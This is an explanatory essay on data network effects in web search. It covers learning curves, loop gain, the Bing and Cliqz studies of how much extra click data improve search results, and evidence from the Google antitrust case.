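# Data network effects: the evidence on whether more user data gives technology firms a lasting advantage

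## What data network effects are and when they compound

A data network effect is a loop in which people's use of a product produces data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. This matters chiefly for competition because, if the loop is strong, an early lead sustains itself and a rival with equally good engineers may never catch up. Most of the debate has been about Google's long dominance of web search, though people now make the same claim about online shops, recommendation services and AI systems.

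A search engine can use people's clicks to improve its results for later users. Suppose a woman whose new television has an odd-looking picture searches for "tv picture looks weird". The engine returns ten links. She skips the first two, clicks the third, reads the page and does not return to the results. The engine now has a record of her query, the links and their order, her click, and the fact that she did not return. In an October 2017 presentation, Google staff described the ten links as an unspoken question to the user about which result is best, and the click as the answer. One click is weak evidence, but once a few hundred people with the same complaint have skipped the same two links, the ranking software can move the third link to the top, and the next person with the problem finds the right page at once.

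Usage data covers whatever people do with a product, such as queries, clicks, purchases, corrections and ratings. A US federal court used a narrower definition for search when it set remedies in the government's antitrust case against Google in September 2025. The court's list, reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, includes the link a person clicks, how long they hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they return from the page.

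Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish across-user learning, where data on many users improve the product for everyone, from within-user learning, where one user's history improves the product for that user. Their example of across-user learning is Google Maps, which uses data from every driver's phone to improve the traffic predictions that all drivers see. A smart thermostat that learns when its owner likes the heating on is an example of within-user learning. The owner has a reason to keep the thermostat, since a new one would have to start over, but gains nothing when a neighbour buys the same model. So only across-user learning can produce a data network effect, a point Hagiu and Wright also stress in Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021).

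Many products do both at once. Online shops recommend goods to a customer by finding other customers with similar tastes. *The role of data for digital markets contestability* (Krämer, Schnurr and Broughton Micova, 2020) points out that a longer record on one customer improves the recommendations for others too, because the software can find better matches.

### Effects that look similar

Big firms have several advantages that have nothing to do with learning from data, and people often lump them together.

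In an ordinary network effect, a product gains value from its current users. A telephone is useful because its owner can call other subscribers, and it becomes worthless if they leave. By contrast, the value of a product that has learned from its users depends on past customers, including those who have since left, as Hagiu and Wright note. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, draws the ordinary loop with two steps (more customers, higher value for each) and the data loop with three (more data, a better product, more usage), which gives the data loop more places to fail. Review sites are easily mistaken for examples of data network effects. TripAdvisor becomes more useful as more travellers write reviews, but the travellers are informing each other, and the company need not learn anything from their behaviour.

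Economies of scale from fixed costs don't depend on user data. A search engine has to crawl and index the web whether it serves a thousand people or a billion, so its cost per user would fall as it grew even if it deleted all its click data.

The closest parallel to data network effects is learning by doing, in which a manufacturer's costs fall as it makes more of a product. Hagiu and Wright point out that learning from customer data instead raises what customers will pay. It can also tailor a product to each customer and improve it while people are still using it. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, nevertheless classed search as learning by doing at a 2016 event held by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. He argued that more customers bring more revenue, which the firm reinvests in a better service, as any business would. Bruegel's *Search engines, big data and network effects* (2016)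 counters that data make the effect stronger in search than in normal businesses, because each new user also supplies material for improving the algorithm. The effect Varian described depends on revenue and would exist without any data loop. Because large firms have plenty of both money and data, it is hard to measure the loop's effect separately.

### The four links

Taken apart, the claim that more user data gives a firm a lasting advantage has four links:

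1. Use of the product yields data that rivals lack.
2. The data improve the product.
3. The improvement lasts.
4. The improvement wins more users.

All four conditions have to hold, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A retailer may own sales records that no rival can see and still not forecast any better with them. Clicks on last week's news may improve only last week's results. A search engine can be measurably better than its competitor while most people keep using whichever one came with their phone.

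The first link deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, since rivals can often buy similar data or collect their own. The economist Chevalier, commenting on a later paper by Varian, accepts that data probably face decreasing returns like other resources. She adds that exclusive ownership of a body of data could conceivably, in some cases, give an incumbent a nearly insurmountable advantage. Her exception depends heavily on that exclusivity. Hagiu is blunter about the general claim. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can't* quotes him describing executives' faith in an unbeatable data loop as usually wrong.

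### An argument inside Google

Varian had been arguing against the loop for years by then. In a 2007 newspaper interview, excerpted in Econlib's *Hal Varian on G* (2007), he said search was not a winner-take-all market because users can switch by typing a different address. A reader of the Freakonomics blog later asked him whether a hidden network effect explained Google's entrenched position. Varian (2008) answered on Google's blog in *Our secret sauce*. In the part quoted by Gawker's *Why does Google do so well?*, he concluded that Google could not fall back on economies of scale, switching costs or network effects. He attributed its success to better recipes, not to more or better ingredients.

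Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, made the statistical argument in an interview in August 2009, just after Microsoft and Yahoo had agreed to join forces in search. The Noisy Channel's *Google's Chief Economist Hal Varian Talks Stats 101* (2009) reproduces the key part. Varian said that an estimate's accuracy grows with the square root of the sample size, so a firm needs four times the data to make an estimate twice as accurate. He also observed that Google's traffic was growing by more than 40% a year, which doubles it in about two years. Yahoo therefore had about as much traffic as Google had two years earlier, when Google was already a perfectly good search engine. Google tested new ideas on 1% or 0.5% of its traffic, and a firm half its size could test them on 2%.

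Udi Manber, a senior search engineer at Google, had concerns about this, and Varian wrote to him on 25 August to explain himself. Manber (2009) replied that it was "absolutely not true that scale is not important". He said that experiments on the user interface did use a small percentage of traffic, but ranking used a lot more.

Varian and Manber were partly addressing different questions, and they can both be right. Varian argued in the emails that doubling Google's size less than doubles its quality, while Manber argued that Google makes good use of all the data it gets. Varian admitted that he was being loose about how to measure quality, and it is hard to know what "twice as good" would mean for a page of search results. But Manber was clearly right that the number of users a firm needs to test a change is different from the number it needs to learn which page answers which query.

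Later company documents, which the US Department of Justice released in 2023 as trial exhibits, strongly support Manber's view. In slides for an internal meeting in December 2016, Google (2023) wrote of its ranking, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." The engine watches how people react to a document and memorises the response, so each searcher benefits from billions of earlier reactions and adds a few that help later searchers. According to the same slides, this fails for documents that are new, recently changed or rarely shown. Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), a presentation from May 2020, compares search to a potluck dinner to which every guest brings one dish, and names learning from logs as the main mechanism behind ranking.

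This is strong evidence that Google's ranking relied on clicks, but weaker evidence about how much scale matters. The 2020 speaker admitted to "selling something", the idea that the logging team should keep the ranking team's needs in mind. Varian was speaking for a company that critics had begun to call a monopoly, so he had good reason to play down scale. Neither said how much worse the results would be with half the clicks, which would settle the question.

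### Three learning curves

That number depends on the learning curve, the relation between the amount of data a firm has and the quality of its product. Nearly everyone agrees that the curve shows diminishing returns, so each additional unit of data improves the product by less than the one before. How fast the returns diminish determines whether a big firm's advantage fades as everybody accumulates data.

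Varian's square-root law is the standard error formula from introductory statistics. Suppose a search engine is estimating *p*, the true rate at which people click a link when they see it. After *n* showings, the typical error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true rate of 30%, the error is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 showings, 2.3 points after 400 and under half a point after 10,000. The engine cannot reliably distinguish a 30% link from a 33% link after 100 showings of each, but it can after 10,000. More clicks on those two links are then close to useless, because the better one is already ranked higher.

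The *n* in that formula, however, is the number of showings for one query, not the firm's total traffic. One commenter on The Noisy Channel pointed out at the time that doubling or tripling the number of users can still help with queries that people type only a few hundred times a day.

The second curve is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in data adds the same amount of quality. Returns diminish severely here too. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 records adds one point of quality, the next point takes another 90,000 records and the one after that 900,000. But the gains never stop. Bruegel's article cites 2013 work by Fortuny, Martens and Provost, who built predictive models from detailed records of behaviour in nine settings, from book reviews to banking transactions. They found some diminishing returns but no ceiling, even at very large scale, which is consistent with a logarithmic curve.

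The third is S-shaped. A little data is no use, then quality climbs quickly, and finally it levels off. Hagiu and Wright use a simple version with straight lines, in which learning adds nothing until the firm has served a minimum number of customers, then adds a fixed amount per customer until it reaches a maximum. The flat beginning occurs in recommendation systems, where engineers call it the cold-start problem. Krämer and colleagues explain that these systems need a minimum of feedback on each user and each product before they can work.

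Suppose a small firm has 100 units of data and a large one has 1,000. If both grow their data a hundredfold, the large firm still has ten times as much.

Under the square-root law, with error equal to 1/√*n*, the small firm starts with an error of 0.1 and the large firm with 0.032. After the growth, their errors are 0.01 and 0.0032, so the gap between them has fallen from 0.068 to 0.0068. The large firm's lead can never exceed the small firm's remaining error, because even infinite data would only reduce the large firm's error to zero.

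Under the logarithmic law, with quality equal to log₁₀ *n*, the firms start at 2 and 3 and finish at 4 and 5. The gap was 1 and it is still 1. It would stay at 1 after another hundredfold growth, for as long as the law held. (It cannot hold forever if quality is something like a success rate, which stops at 100%.)

Suppose that on the S-shaped curve, learning begins at 500 units and is complete at 10,000. At first, the small firm has learned nothing and the large firm has learned about 5% of what there is to learn. When both have grown tenfold, the small firm has learned about 5% and the large firm has learned everything. When both have reached a hundred times their original size, the small firm has learned everything too.

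| Learning curve | Gap at the start | Gap after tenfold growth | Gap after hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (difference in error) | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.0068 |
| Logarithmic (difference in quality) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S-shaped (difference in share learned) | 5 points | 95 points | 0 |

All of these curves eventually flatten, but they imply three different futures for the leader, so diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out a lasting lead. This is the flaw in Varian's argument about Yahoo. A rival that stays two years behind closes most of the quality gap under the square-root law but none of it under the logarithmic law. The time lag also grows with the gap in size. At 40% growth a year, a firm with half the leader's traffic needs two years to reach the leader's present level, and a firm with a tenth needs almost seven.

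In the S-shaped case, measuring the gap at a single point in time can mislead badly in either direction. A measurement at the start would make the data advantage look trivial, while one in the middle would make it look decisive just before it disappeared. Hagiu and Wright also show that while both firms are still on the flat beginning of their curves, the firm closer to the point where its own curve starts to rise may have the advantage, even if it has fewer customers. This could happen if the smaller firm has a better algorithm.

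### Loop gain

In the two-firm example, the large firm's data stayed at ten times the small firm's. A data network effect, if it works, changes that ratio, because better quality attracts users, who bring more data. The loop gain, *g*, is the number of further users a firm wins, through data and quality, for each user it first added.

Suppose a firm gains 10 percentage points of the market for some outside reason, such as a deal that makes it the default on a popular phone. With *g* = 0.5, the data from those users improve the product enough to win 5 points more. Those 5 win another 2.5, which win 1.25, and so on. The total is

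10 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …) = 10 / (1 − *g*) = 20.

The loop multiplies the firm's initial gain by 1/(1 − *g*). At *g* = 0.1, a gain of 10 points becomes about 11, a difference hardly anyone would notice. At *g* = 0.5 the gain doubles, and at *g* = 0.9 it grows tenfold. If *g* is one or more, the sum has no limit because each round brings in at least as many users as the last. Growth then continues until the firm runs out of people to win or the learning curve flattens.

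A feedback loop can therefore exist without producing a compounding lead, meaning one that grows because having it speeds up further gains. When *g* is below one, the firm's advantage grows for a while and then levels off, though it can still be large and lasting. The arithmetic also makes the dispute over recipes and ingredients less sharp. If Google won its first 10 points with a better algorithm, as Varian maintained, a loop gain of 0.5 would have doubled that advantage to 20 points.

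Loop gain, *g*, is roughly the product of the four links: how much exclusive data an extra user brings, how much quality the data add, how much of that quality survives until the next round, and how many users it wins. If any of them is near zero, so is *g*. The learning curve determines how much quality the data add, so it strongly affects *g* as a market grows. Suppose the whole market grows a hundredfold, market shares stay the same, and a given improvement in quality always attracts the same percentage of extra users. Under the logarithmic law, *g* does not change, because 1% more data adds the same quality at any size. Under the square-root law, 1% more data still removes about half a percent of the remaining error, but that error is now a tenth as large, so a loop gain of 0.5 drops to 0.05 and the multiplier falls from 2 to about 1.05.

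### Judging quality by clicks

To find out which curve describes search, researchers need to measure quality. They usually use the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks a result, typically the top one. It costs little to collect, is available for billions of searches, and reflects what people do rather than what they say in surveys.

Clicks are a rough guide to a page's quality, since people click the top link partly because it is at the top. An early Google signal divided the number of clicks on a link by the number of times the link appeared. According to a trial exhibit in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025), Google found that the link's position biased the result and had to correct for it. Without such a correction, a mediocre page that starts at the top can collect clicks that seem to justify its place.

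Some searches succeed without a click. Another reader of The Noisy Channel gave the example of a man who searches for his own name to make sure that an embarrassing photograph does not come up, sees that it doesn't, and closes the page satisfied. More clicks can also be a bad sign. According to Google's 2020 presentation on logging, when someone clicks three results, all three are probably bad because the query was hard. The logs don't record whether a result was good, so Google starts from a small set of results whose quality it already knows, looks at how users behave around the good and bad ones, and applies those patterns to everything else. Its staff had worked on inferring quality from behavior fairly steadily for more than 15 years.

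Even a perfect measure of quality wouldn't show whether more data had improved the results, which is harder to establish. Suppose a researcher plots click-through rates against the number of past searches for each query and finds that they rise together. They would do so even if the engine had never learned anything from a click, because popular queries tend to be easier to answer. Millions of people type the name of a large bank, and nearly all of them click the bank's own site, which any competent engine puts first. Few people ask about an obscure drug interaction, and there may be no good page for them to click.

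Comparing whole companies can also mislead. Google has more data than Bing and may give better results, but the better results could be the cause of the extra data, because a better engine attracts more users. The reinvested revenue that Varian describes also gives the larger firm better engineers and more computers. According to Bruegel's article, website owners work harder to rank well on the engine that more people use, and improve their pages in the process. A convincing test has to change only the amount of data, for instance by hiding part of the click record from a ranking algorithm and comparing its results for the same queries with and without the hidden part.

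## How quickly extra clicks stop improving search results

Outside researchers can rarely withhold part of a search engine's click data to measure the effect on its results. Two groups instead picked queries that were new to an engine and tracked the quality of the results as more people searched for them. Following the same query over time avoids comparing easy queries with hard ones. One group consisted mostly of Microsoft staff, and the other used data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

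### New queries on two engines

*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) uses a web browser's logs of more than 500 billion searches on two large, unnamed search engines. The logs show what people typed and what they clicked.

The group began with a naive comparison across all queries. For each query on each day, they counted the clicks it had already received and calculated that day's click-through rate. On both engines, queries with more past clicks had higher rates, with a difference of about 20 percentage points over the whole range. The rate rises with the square root of the logarithm of past clicks, which flattens even faster than a plain logarithm. On this curve, going from 10 clicks to 10,000 adds as much as going from 10,000 to a billion.

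Much of that rise could be because popular queries are easier to answer. To hold difficulty fixed, the group selected queries with fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months but between 1,000 and 2,000 over the full year, which yielded about 8,000 queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other. The group then calculated the click-through rate for successive batches of 100 clicks, from each query's 101st click to its 1,000th, so every batch contained the same queries. The rate rose by about 2.1 percentage points per 1,000 clicks on both engines, with confidence intervals from about 1 point to just over 3.

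The 20-point and 2-point gains cover different ranges of clicks, so comparing them doesn't show that nine tenths of the apparent benefit of data is an illusion. The 20 points come from queries with anything from a handful of past clicks to enormous numbers, while the 2 points cover only a query's first 1,000. Among queries with few past clicks, the naive comparison also shows a gain of about 2 points. The rest of the 20 points comes from queries far more popular than any in the new-query sample. Because learning seemed to slow down after 1,000 clicks, He and colleagues attribute this remainder mostly to differences in query difficulty, but they say they cannot rule out a real effect of data. Their 2 points correspond to roughly a tenfold increase, from 100 clicks to 1,000. If every further tenfold increase also added 2 points, a query with a million clicks would have gained another 6.

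The sample also leaves out each query's first 100 clicks. The group believes that learning is fastest when there is the least data. If so, much of the improvement happens before their measurements begin.

New pages cannot explain the improvement in search results. When a film or a scandal suddenly interests people, websites publish pages about it, and searchers might have been clicking on those. To check, the group labelled a page old if the engine had already crawled it. Old pages received about 98% of the clicks, and their share did not fall as clicks accumulated. For one of the engines, the group could also see where on the results page people clicked, and the clicks moved towards the top as the engine gradually learned to put the right pages first.

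### Queries that mean the same thing

Counting clicks query by query understates how much relevant data a search engine has. He and colleagues give the example of "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant". As far as they could tell, both engines returned excellent results the first time anyone typed it, because both had plenty of data on similar searches.

To measure how much rare queries overlap, the group mapped 4.8 billion queries to the 3.3 billion pages that people clicked after typing them. They clustered pages that people reached from much the same queries, and treated each cluster as one intent, meaning what the searcher wants. About 1.1 billion seemingly unique queries expressed some 118 million intents.

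That figure excludes clusters with only one query, which made up about three quarters of all clusters. A human auditor accepted 69% of the matches for 100 sample queries, so the real overlap is probably somewhat smaller.

The group then repeated the new-query analysis with two kinds of data, searches for the query itself and searches for related queries. An extra 1,000 related searches predicted a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for an extra 1,000 direct searches. The paper nevertheless describes direct data as more important. The estimate for related searches is too imprecise to settle which kind matters more, since it ranges from almost nothing to 4.5 points.

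A small rival can answer many queries it has never seen before, but it needs clicks to learn which queries are related. When the researchers restricted their own data, they found far fewer links between queries.

### Is two points a lot?

He and colleagues caution that a difference of 2 to 3 points matters more than it may appear to. The click-through rate for rare queries was about 70% on both engines, but any competent newcomer would satisfy many searchers on its first day. If a newcomer could reach 60% "off the shelf", competitors would differ only in the 10 points between 60% and 70%, and 2 to 3 points would be 20 to 30% of that range.

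This is a fair point, but the answer depends on the newcomer starting at 60%, a figure the group chose only as an illustration. If the newcomer started at 50%, the same gain would be 10 to 15% of the range. Judging how much 2 points matter requires knowing how well an engine would do with no click data.

The group concluded that both engines were well into diminishing returns but would still benefit significantly from more data on perhaps half of all distinct queries, which account for 15% of searches. They also thought that a major improvement in the algorithm could outweigh the larger engine's advantage in data.

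Varian argued that Yahoo had as much traffic as Google had had two years earlier. One objection is that the web to be searched grows along with the data. AltaVista, a leading search engine of the 1990s, indexed millions of pages, while modern engines index billions. A rival that reaches the leader's old level of traffic therefore has to use it to search a bigger web.

### The Bing logs

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using Bing's internal search logs in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a paper about why Google's market share is so large. They took a random sample of 43,991 queries for which Bing had no recorded search between January 2021 and January 2022, then followed every search for them over the next year, about 12 million. Their average click rate, 23.5%, is much lower than the rates in the earlier study because they count only clicks on the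 top link.

Because some queries are harder than others, the study uses query fixed effects, a standard statistical method that gives each query its own baseline. Only changes from that baseline count as evidence of learning.

The people who enter the same query can change over time. When a news story breaks, people want to read about it. Someone who searches a month later may only want to check the date, which they can see without clicking. In Bing's logs, click-through rates tend to fall as a query ages, then jump when Bing changes the top link. Tracking each query's clicks over time would therefore mix the effect of changing searchers with the effect of changing results.

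Allcott and colleagues separate them with the front-door method, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1995. Researchers can use it to measure how one thing affects another when the whole effect passes through a step they can observe.

*The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) illustrates its method with Uber and Lyft rides. Passengers who agree to share a ride tip less, but that may be because thrifty people choose the cheaper option. Passengers who agree may still ride alone, since the app may find nobody going the same way. The researchers therefore estimate how often agreeing leads to a shared ride. Then, among passengers who agreed, they compare the tips of those who shared with the tips of those who rode alone. Multiplying the two results gives the effect of agreeing to share on tips. This effect is small, and most of the difference in tips comes from the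 sort of people who choose sharing.

In the Bing study, past searches play the part of agreeing to share, the ranking plays the part of the shared ride, and clicks play the part of tips. The calculation goes like this:

1. For each query, estimate how often people click each link that Bing has put at the top, adjusting for the number of searches the query had received by then.
2. For every search, replace what the user actually did with the estimate for the link that was at the top.
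3. Measure how those estimates change as searches accumulate.

Suppose Bing puts link A at the top for a query's first 50 searches, and 20% of people click it. Bing then switches to link B, and 19% click. Over the same stretch, the click-through rate falls by 5 points among other queries of the same age whose top link stays the same. Without that 5-point decline, link B would have got 24%, so the method counts the switch as an improvement of 4 points even though the share of people clicking fell.

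### The fitted curve

Allcott and colleagues fit their results to this equation:

*r* = *α* + *β* × (*n*^(1 − *θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*)

Here *r* is the click-through rate after *n* searches, *α* is the query's starting level, *β* sets the size of the gains, and *θ* determines how quickly they shrink. If *θ* is 0, every search adds the same amount. If *θ* is 1, the curve is logarithmic, and above 1 it flattens faster.

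The estimates are 0.0056 for *β* and 0.9458 for *θ*. For the first ten searches, 10^0.0542 is about 1.133, so the gain is 0.0056 × 0.133 / 0.0542, or 1.4 percentage points. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Past searches for the query | Points added | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 100 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

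The gains grow slightly from row to row because *θ* is a little below 1, though the margin of error includes *θ* = 1, which would make the curve a pure logarithm. The value of one more search still falls very quickly, from about half a point at the start to less than a thousandth of a point after 1,000 searches.

The curve roughly matches the earlier evidence. Between 300 and 1,900 searches it rises by 1.5 points, compared with the gain of about 2 points that Allcott and colleagues read from the 2017 study. Between 1 and 5,000 searches it rises by 6.1 points, somewhat more than the 3 to 5 points that Schaefer and Sapi found in Yahoo's logs.

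This is evidence against Varian's square-root law. With a curve this close to logarithmic, Google's advantage would not shrink just because every search engine had more data, but it could still be small.

To estimate how much more data would help Bing, Allcott and colleagues multiplied its data on every query by 4.28, which they describe as roughly matching Google's market share. Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. The fitted curve starts at 18.1% for a query that Bing has seen once, so repeated searches for the same query have already raised the rate by about 5.4 percentage points, and data on Google's scale would add another 1.3.

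The factor of 4.28 looks low, but the curve is so flat that the exact ratio makes little difference. In the paper's own model of the US desktop market, Google has 88.9% and Bing has 11.1%, a ratio of eight. Putting eight into the equation gives 25.4%, and a ratio of 20 gives only 26.3%.

Which queries the extra data cover matters more than how much there is. If Bing had another 1,000 searches for every query, its rate would reach 25.0%, a bigger gain than it would get from 4.28 times as much data. Most of the improvement would be on rare queries. Multiplying Bing's data by 4.28 adds only about ten searches to a query that has had three, so it does little for rare queries.

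### How far to trust the estimate

Allcott and colleagues call this analysis more speculative than the rest of their paper because the front-door method relies on strong assumptions. One is that having more data on a query affects clicks only by changing which results appear and in what order. This seems reasonable because a search engine is unlikely to redesign its page for one query.

The assumption that nothing else drives both the number of searches and the ranking is harder to accept. A big news story makes people search, and it also leads newspapers to publish better pages, which Bing then puts at the top. Bing's engineers may also improve the algorithm during the year, which would improve later results regardless of the query's own clicks. In both cases the method would overestimate the benefit of data. The finding that 98% of clicks went to old pages makes the news problem less worrying,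 though it comes from different queries several years earlier. The method also has an error in the other direction, because it measures only the top link and misses any improvement further down the page.

Many economists doubt that the method's assumptions often hold in practice. In the standard example, smoking causes cancer through tar in the lungs. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, objects that even people who use this example will not defend its assumptions. A dangerous workplace, for instance, could cause both tar deposits and cancer. Bing is a better case because reordering links is a large part of what a search engine does with clicks.

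The sample also lacks the most common queries. No query in it had more than 2,980 searches, while some queries on Bing receive millions, so most of the last row of the table is extrapolation. If the true curve levels off above 3,000 searches, Google's data are worth less than the estimate suggests. Old queries might also respond differently from new ones.

A bigger gap is that neither study measures how much an engine learns from clicks in general. When someone types a new query into Bing, its ranking software has already learned from an enormous number of other searches. Both studies measure only what clicks on the query itself add to that knowledge, so they don't show how much worse Bing would be if it had always had a tenth as many clicks on everything.

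Allcott and colleagues address part of this by adding data on the 50 queries most closely related to each new one. They find that a search for a very closely related query is worth about 40% of a search for the query itself, but few queries have one that closely related. Including the related queries raises the predicted effect of Google's data from 1.3 points to 1.5. He and colleagues found stronger evidence of spillovers, although their estimate was imprecise. Using only 50 related queries could also miss some spillovers, because clicks on unrelated queries could help an engine learn which websites people find useful.

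Clicks have become a worse measure of search quality. Li and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called a search that satisfies the user without a click a "good abandonment". A search engine can therefore lower its click-through rate by getting better at answering questions on the results page.

This matters more now that Google often puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, on the results page. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. The data are observational, and overviews may appear for questions that would have attracted fewer clicks anyway. The Bing data end in January 2023, before Google introduced the feature, so the fitted curve may describe search today poorly.

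Microsoft also had a stake in the answer, since the more data matter, the stronger the case for making Google share its data with Bing. Five of the 2017 study's six authors worked at Microsoft. One of them, Preston McAfee, was its chief economist until that year and had worked at Yahoo and Google before that, according to *R. Preston McAfee*, an interview by Price (2018). Bing supplied the data for the later study, and three of its five authors, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, had worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Gentzkow, had done litigation consulting for Google and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded.

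The later study found a small effect of data, whereas a study shaped by Microsoft's interests would probably have found a large one. The 2017 paper is closer to what Microsoft might have wanted because it describes both engines as "data starved", though the gains it measured are also modest.

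## Rare queries and models that need less user data

Allcott and colleagues estimated that data on Google's scale would raise Bing's click-through rate by 1.3 percentage points, averaged over the searches in their sample. That average could reflect slightly better results for every search, or no change for nine searches in ten and a gain of 13 points for the tenth. The second possibility is much worse for a small rival, because people notice when an engine can't find a page they know exists, whereas they hardly notice a slightly better list of links.

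Popular queries are therefore a poor guide to how much data an engine needs. Any engine has more clicks than it can use on "facebook" but almost none on the opening hours of a village bakery, where more data can still improve its results. Rare queries like this make up most searches, at least on a small engine.

### The Cliqz experiment

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that withheld part of a search engine's click data. Cliqz, a small German search engine that promised its users privacy, ran the experiment for the researchers in late April 2020, days before it closed.

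They describe a page of results as *r* = *f*(*q*, *I*, *D*; *θ*), where *q* is the query, *I* is the engine's index of web pages, *D* is its record of past clicks and *θ* stands for the settings of its algorithm. Cliqz kept everything except *D* fixed.

The queries came from a panel of German users whose browsers reported their searches on any engine, including Google. Cliqz sorted one week's queries by popularity, split them into five groups and drew 1,000 from each. It then produced results for all 5,000 queries with 12 amounts of click data, from all of it down to 0.1%.

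The study used human ratings rather than click-through rates because Cliqz did not want to show its users deliberately worsened results. Two research assistants and 563 online workers rated the top five links for 493 of the queries on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated Cliqz's results at five of the data levels, along with Google's and Bing's, without knowing which engine had produced them. When Cliqz found nothing, the researchers gave it a 1.

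The paper's supplement, *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, lists the average ratings. Cliqz is using all its data here.

| Query group | Share of distinct queries | Searches per week, per query | Share of traffic | Cliqz | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| Popular | 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
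| Less popular | 4% | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 |
| Rare | 20% | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
| Rarest | 75% | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 |

Cliqz nearly matched Google on the three more popular groups of queries but fell well behind on the two rare groups, which make up 74% of traffic. Weighted by traffic, Google's overall lead is about 0.75 of a point, and the rare groups account for roughly 93% of it.

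Google's algorithm might simply handle rare queries better, so the experiment also compares Cliqz's results with different amounts of data. The next table shows how many rating points Cliqz lost with less data, calculated from a regression in the supplement that controls for differences between queries and between raters.

| Query group | Loss at 50% of data | At 20% | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
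| Most popular | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 (a gain) | 0.61 |
| Popular | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Less popular | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 3.14 |
| Rare | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 2.78 |
| Rarest | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 2.79 |

Klein and colleagues conclude that quality levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data for the three more popular groups. In the regression, the less popular group appears to level off somewhat later, since its quality still rises by a third of a point between 20% and 100%. For the rare groups, quality was still rising at 100% of Cliqz's data. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured how many of Cliqz's top five links matched Google's.

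Much of the loss in quality came from queries that returned no results. With all its data, Cliqz returned nothing for 3% of the 493 queries, and with 1% of its data it returned nothing for half of them. When the researchers considered only queries for which Cliqz always found something, which are presumably easier, Google's lead on the rarest group fell from 1 point to about 0.5.

### What the experiment leaves open

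Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for two reasons, and both are open to doubt.

One reason is that Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm for each amount of data. In practice *θ* depends on *D*, because an engine uses its click records to tune its settings, so an engine with fewer clicks would plausibly have a worse algorithm too. But engineers who had only ever had a tenth of Cliqz's clicks would have designed their engine to rely more on the text of pages and less on clicks. Taking data away from a system designed around them can therefore do more harm than never having had them.

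The other reason is how Cliqz reduced its data. It multiplied every click count by the same fraction, so at the 1% level, pages with 1,000 and 300 clicks became pages with 10 and 3. A real engine with 1% of the data would have noisier counts and might rank the two pages in the wrong order. For popular queries, this scaling does make the estimates conservative.

When Cliqz thinned the data, it rounded every click count down, so rare queries lost more data than the percentages suggest. A page with a single click keeps half a click at the 50% level, which rounds down to zero. In the supplement's example, seven pairs of queries and pages have 15 clicks in total, and only 4 remain at the 50% level. Even the 90% level removes every single-click record, whereas randomly deleting a tenth of all clicks would keep nine in ten of them. Rare queries depend most on these records, so the experiment probably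 exaggerates how quickly their results worsen as data shrink.

It also cannot show what would happen if Cliqz had more data. If every further doubling of its data added as much as the last, Cliqz would need about nine times its data to match Google on the rarest queries and about 64 times on the rare ones. There is no evidence that the gains would continue at that rate, and Klein and colleagues call it an open question whether Cliqz could ever have produced results comparable to Google's.

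They also describe a field experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), which avoids some of these problems. A smaller Chinese search engine had been receiving data from the market leader through a software connection. When the researchers cut the connection for some users, the click-through rate on search suggestions fell by 4.6%. The experiment measured real users' clicks, and the engine could adapt to the loss. But the information it had been receiving may have reflected the leader's algorithm as well as its data.

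The German finance ministry paid for the Cliqz study, and one of its authors, Jens Prüfer, has argued since at least 2012 that dominant search engines should have to share their data. The funding and his advocacy are unlikely to have affected the results much, because the ratings were blind. They may have had more influence on the paper's claim that data sharing is necessary for competition, which goes well beyond what one small engine's ratings can establish.

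### How much more Google sees

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. He found that Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2024). Navboost, one of Google's main ranking systems, used 13 months of clicks, a number that Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect.

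Google therefore gets about 16 times as many clicks as Bing. On the curve that Allcott and colleagues fitted, 16 times as much data on every query would raise Bing's click-through rate to about 26%. But multiplying Bing's data would not help with a query Bing has never received, because there are no clicks to multiply.

Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the plaintiffs, tried to measure how many such queries there are. He took 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing over seven days. Of these, 93% were typed only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing.

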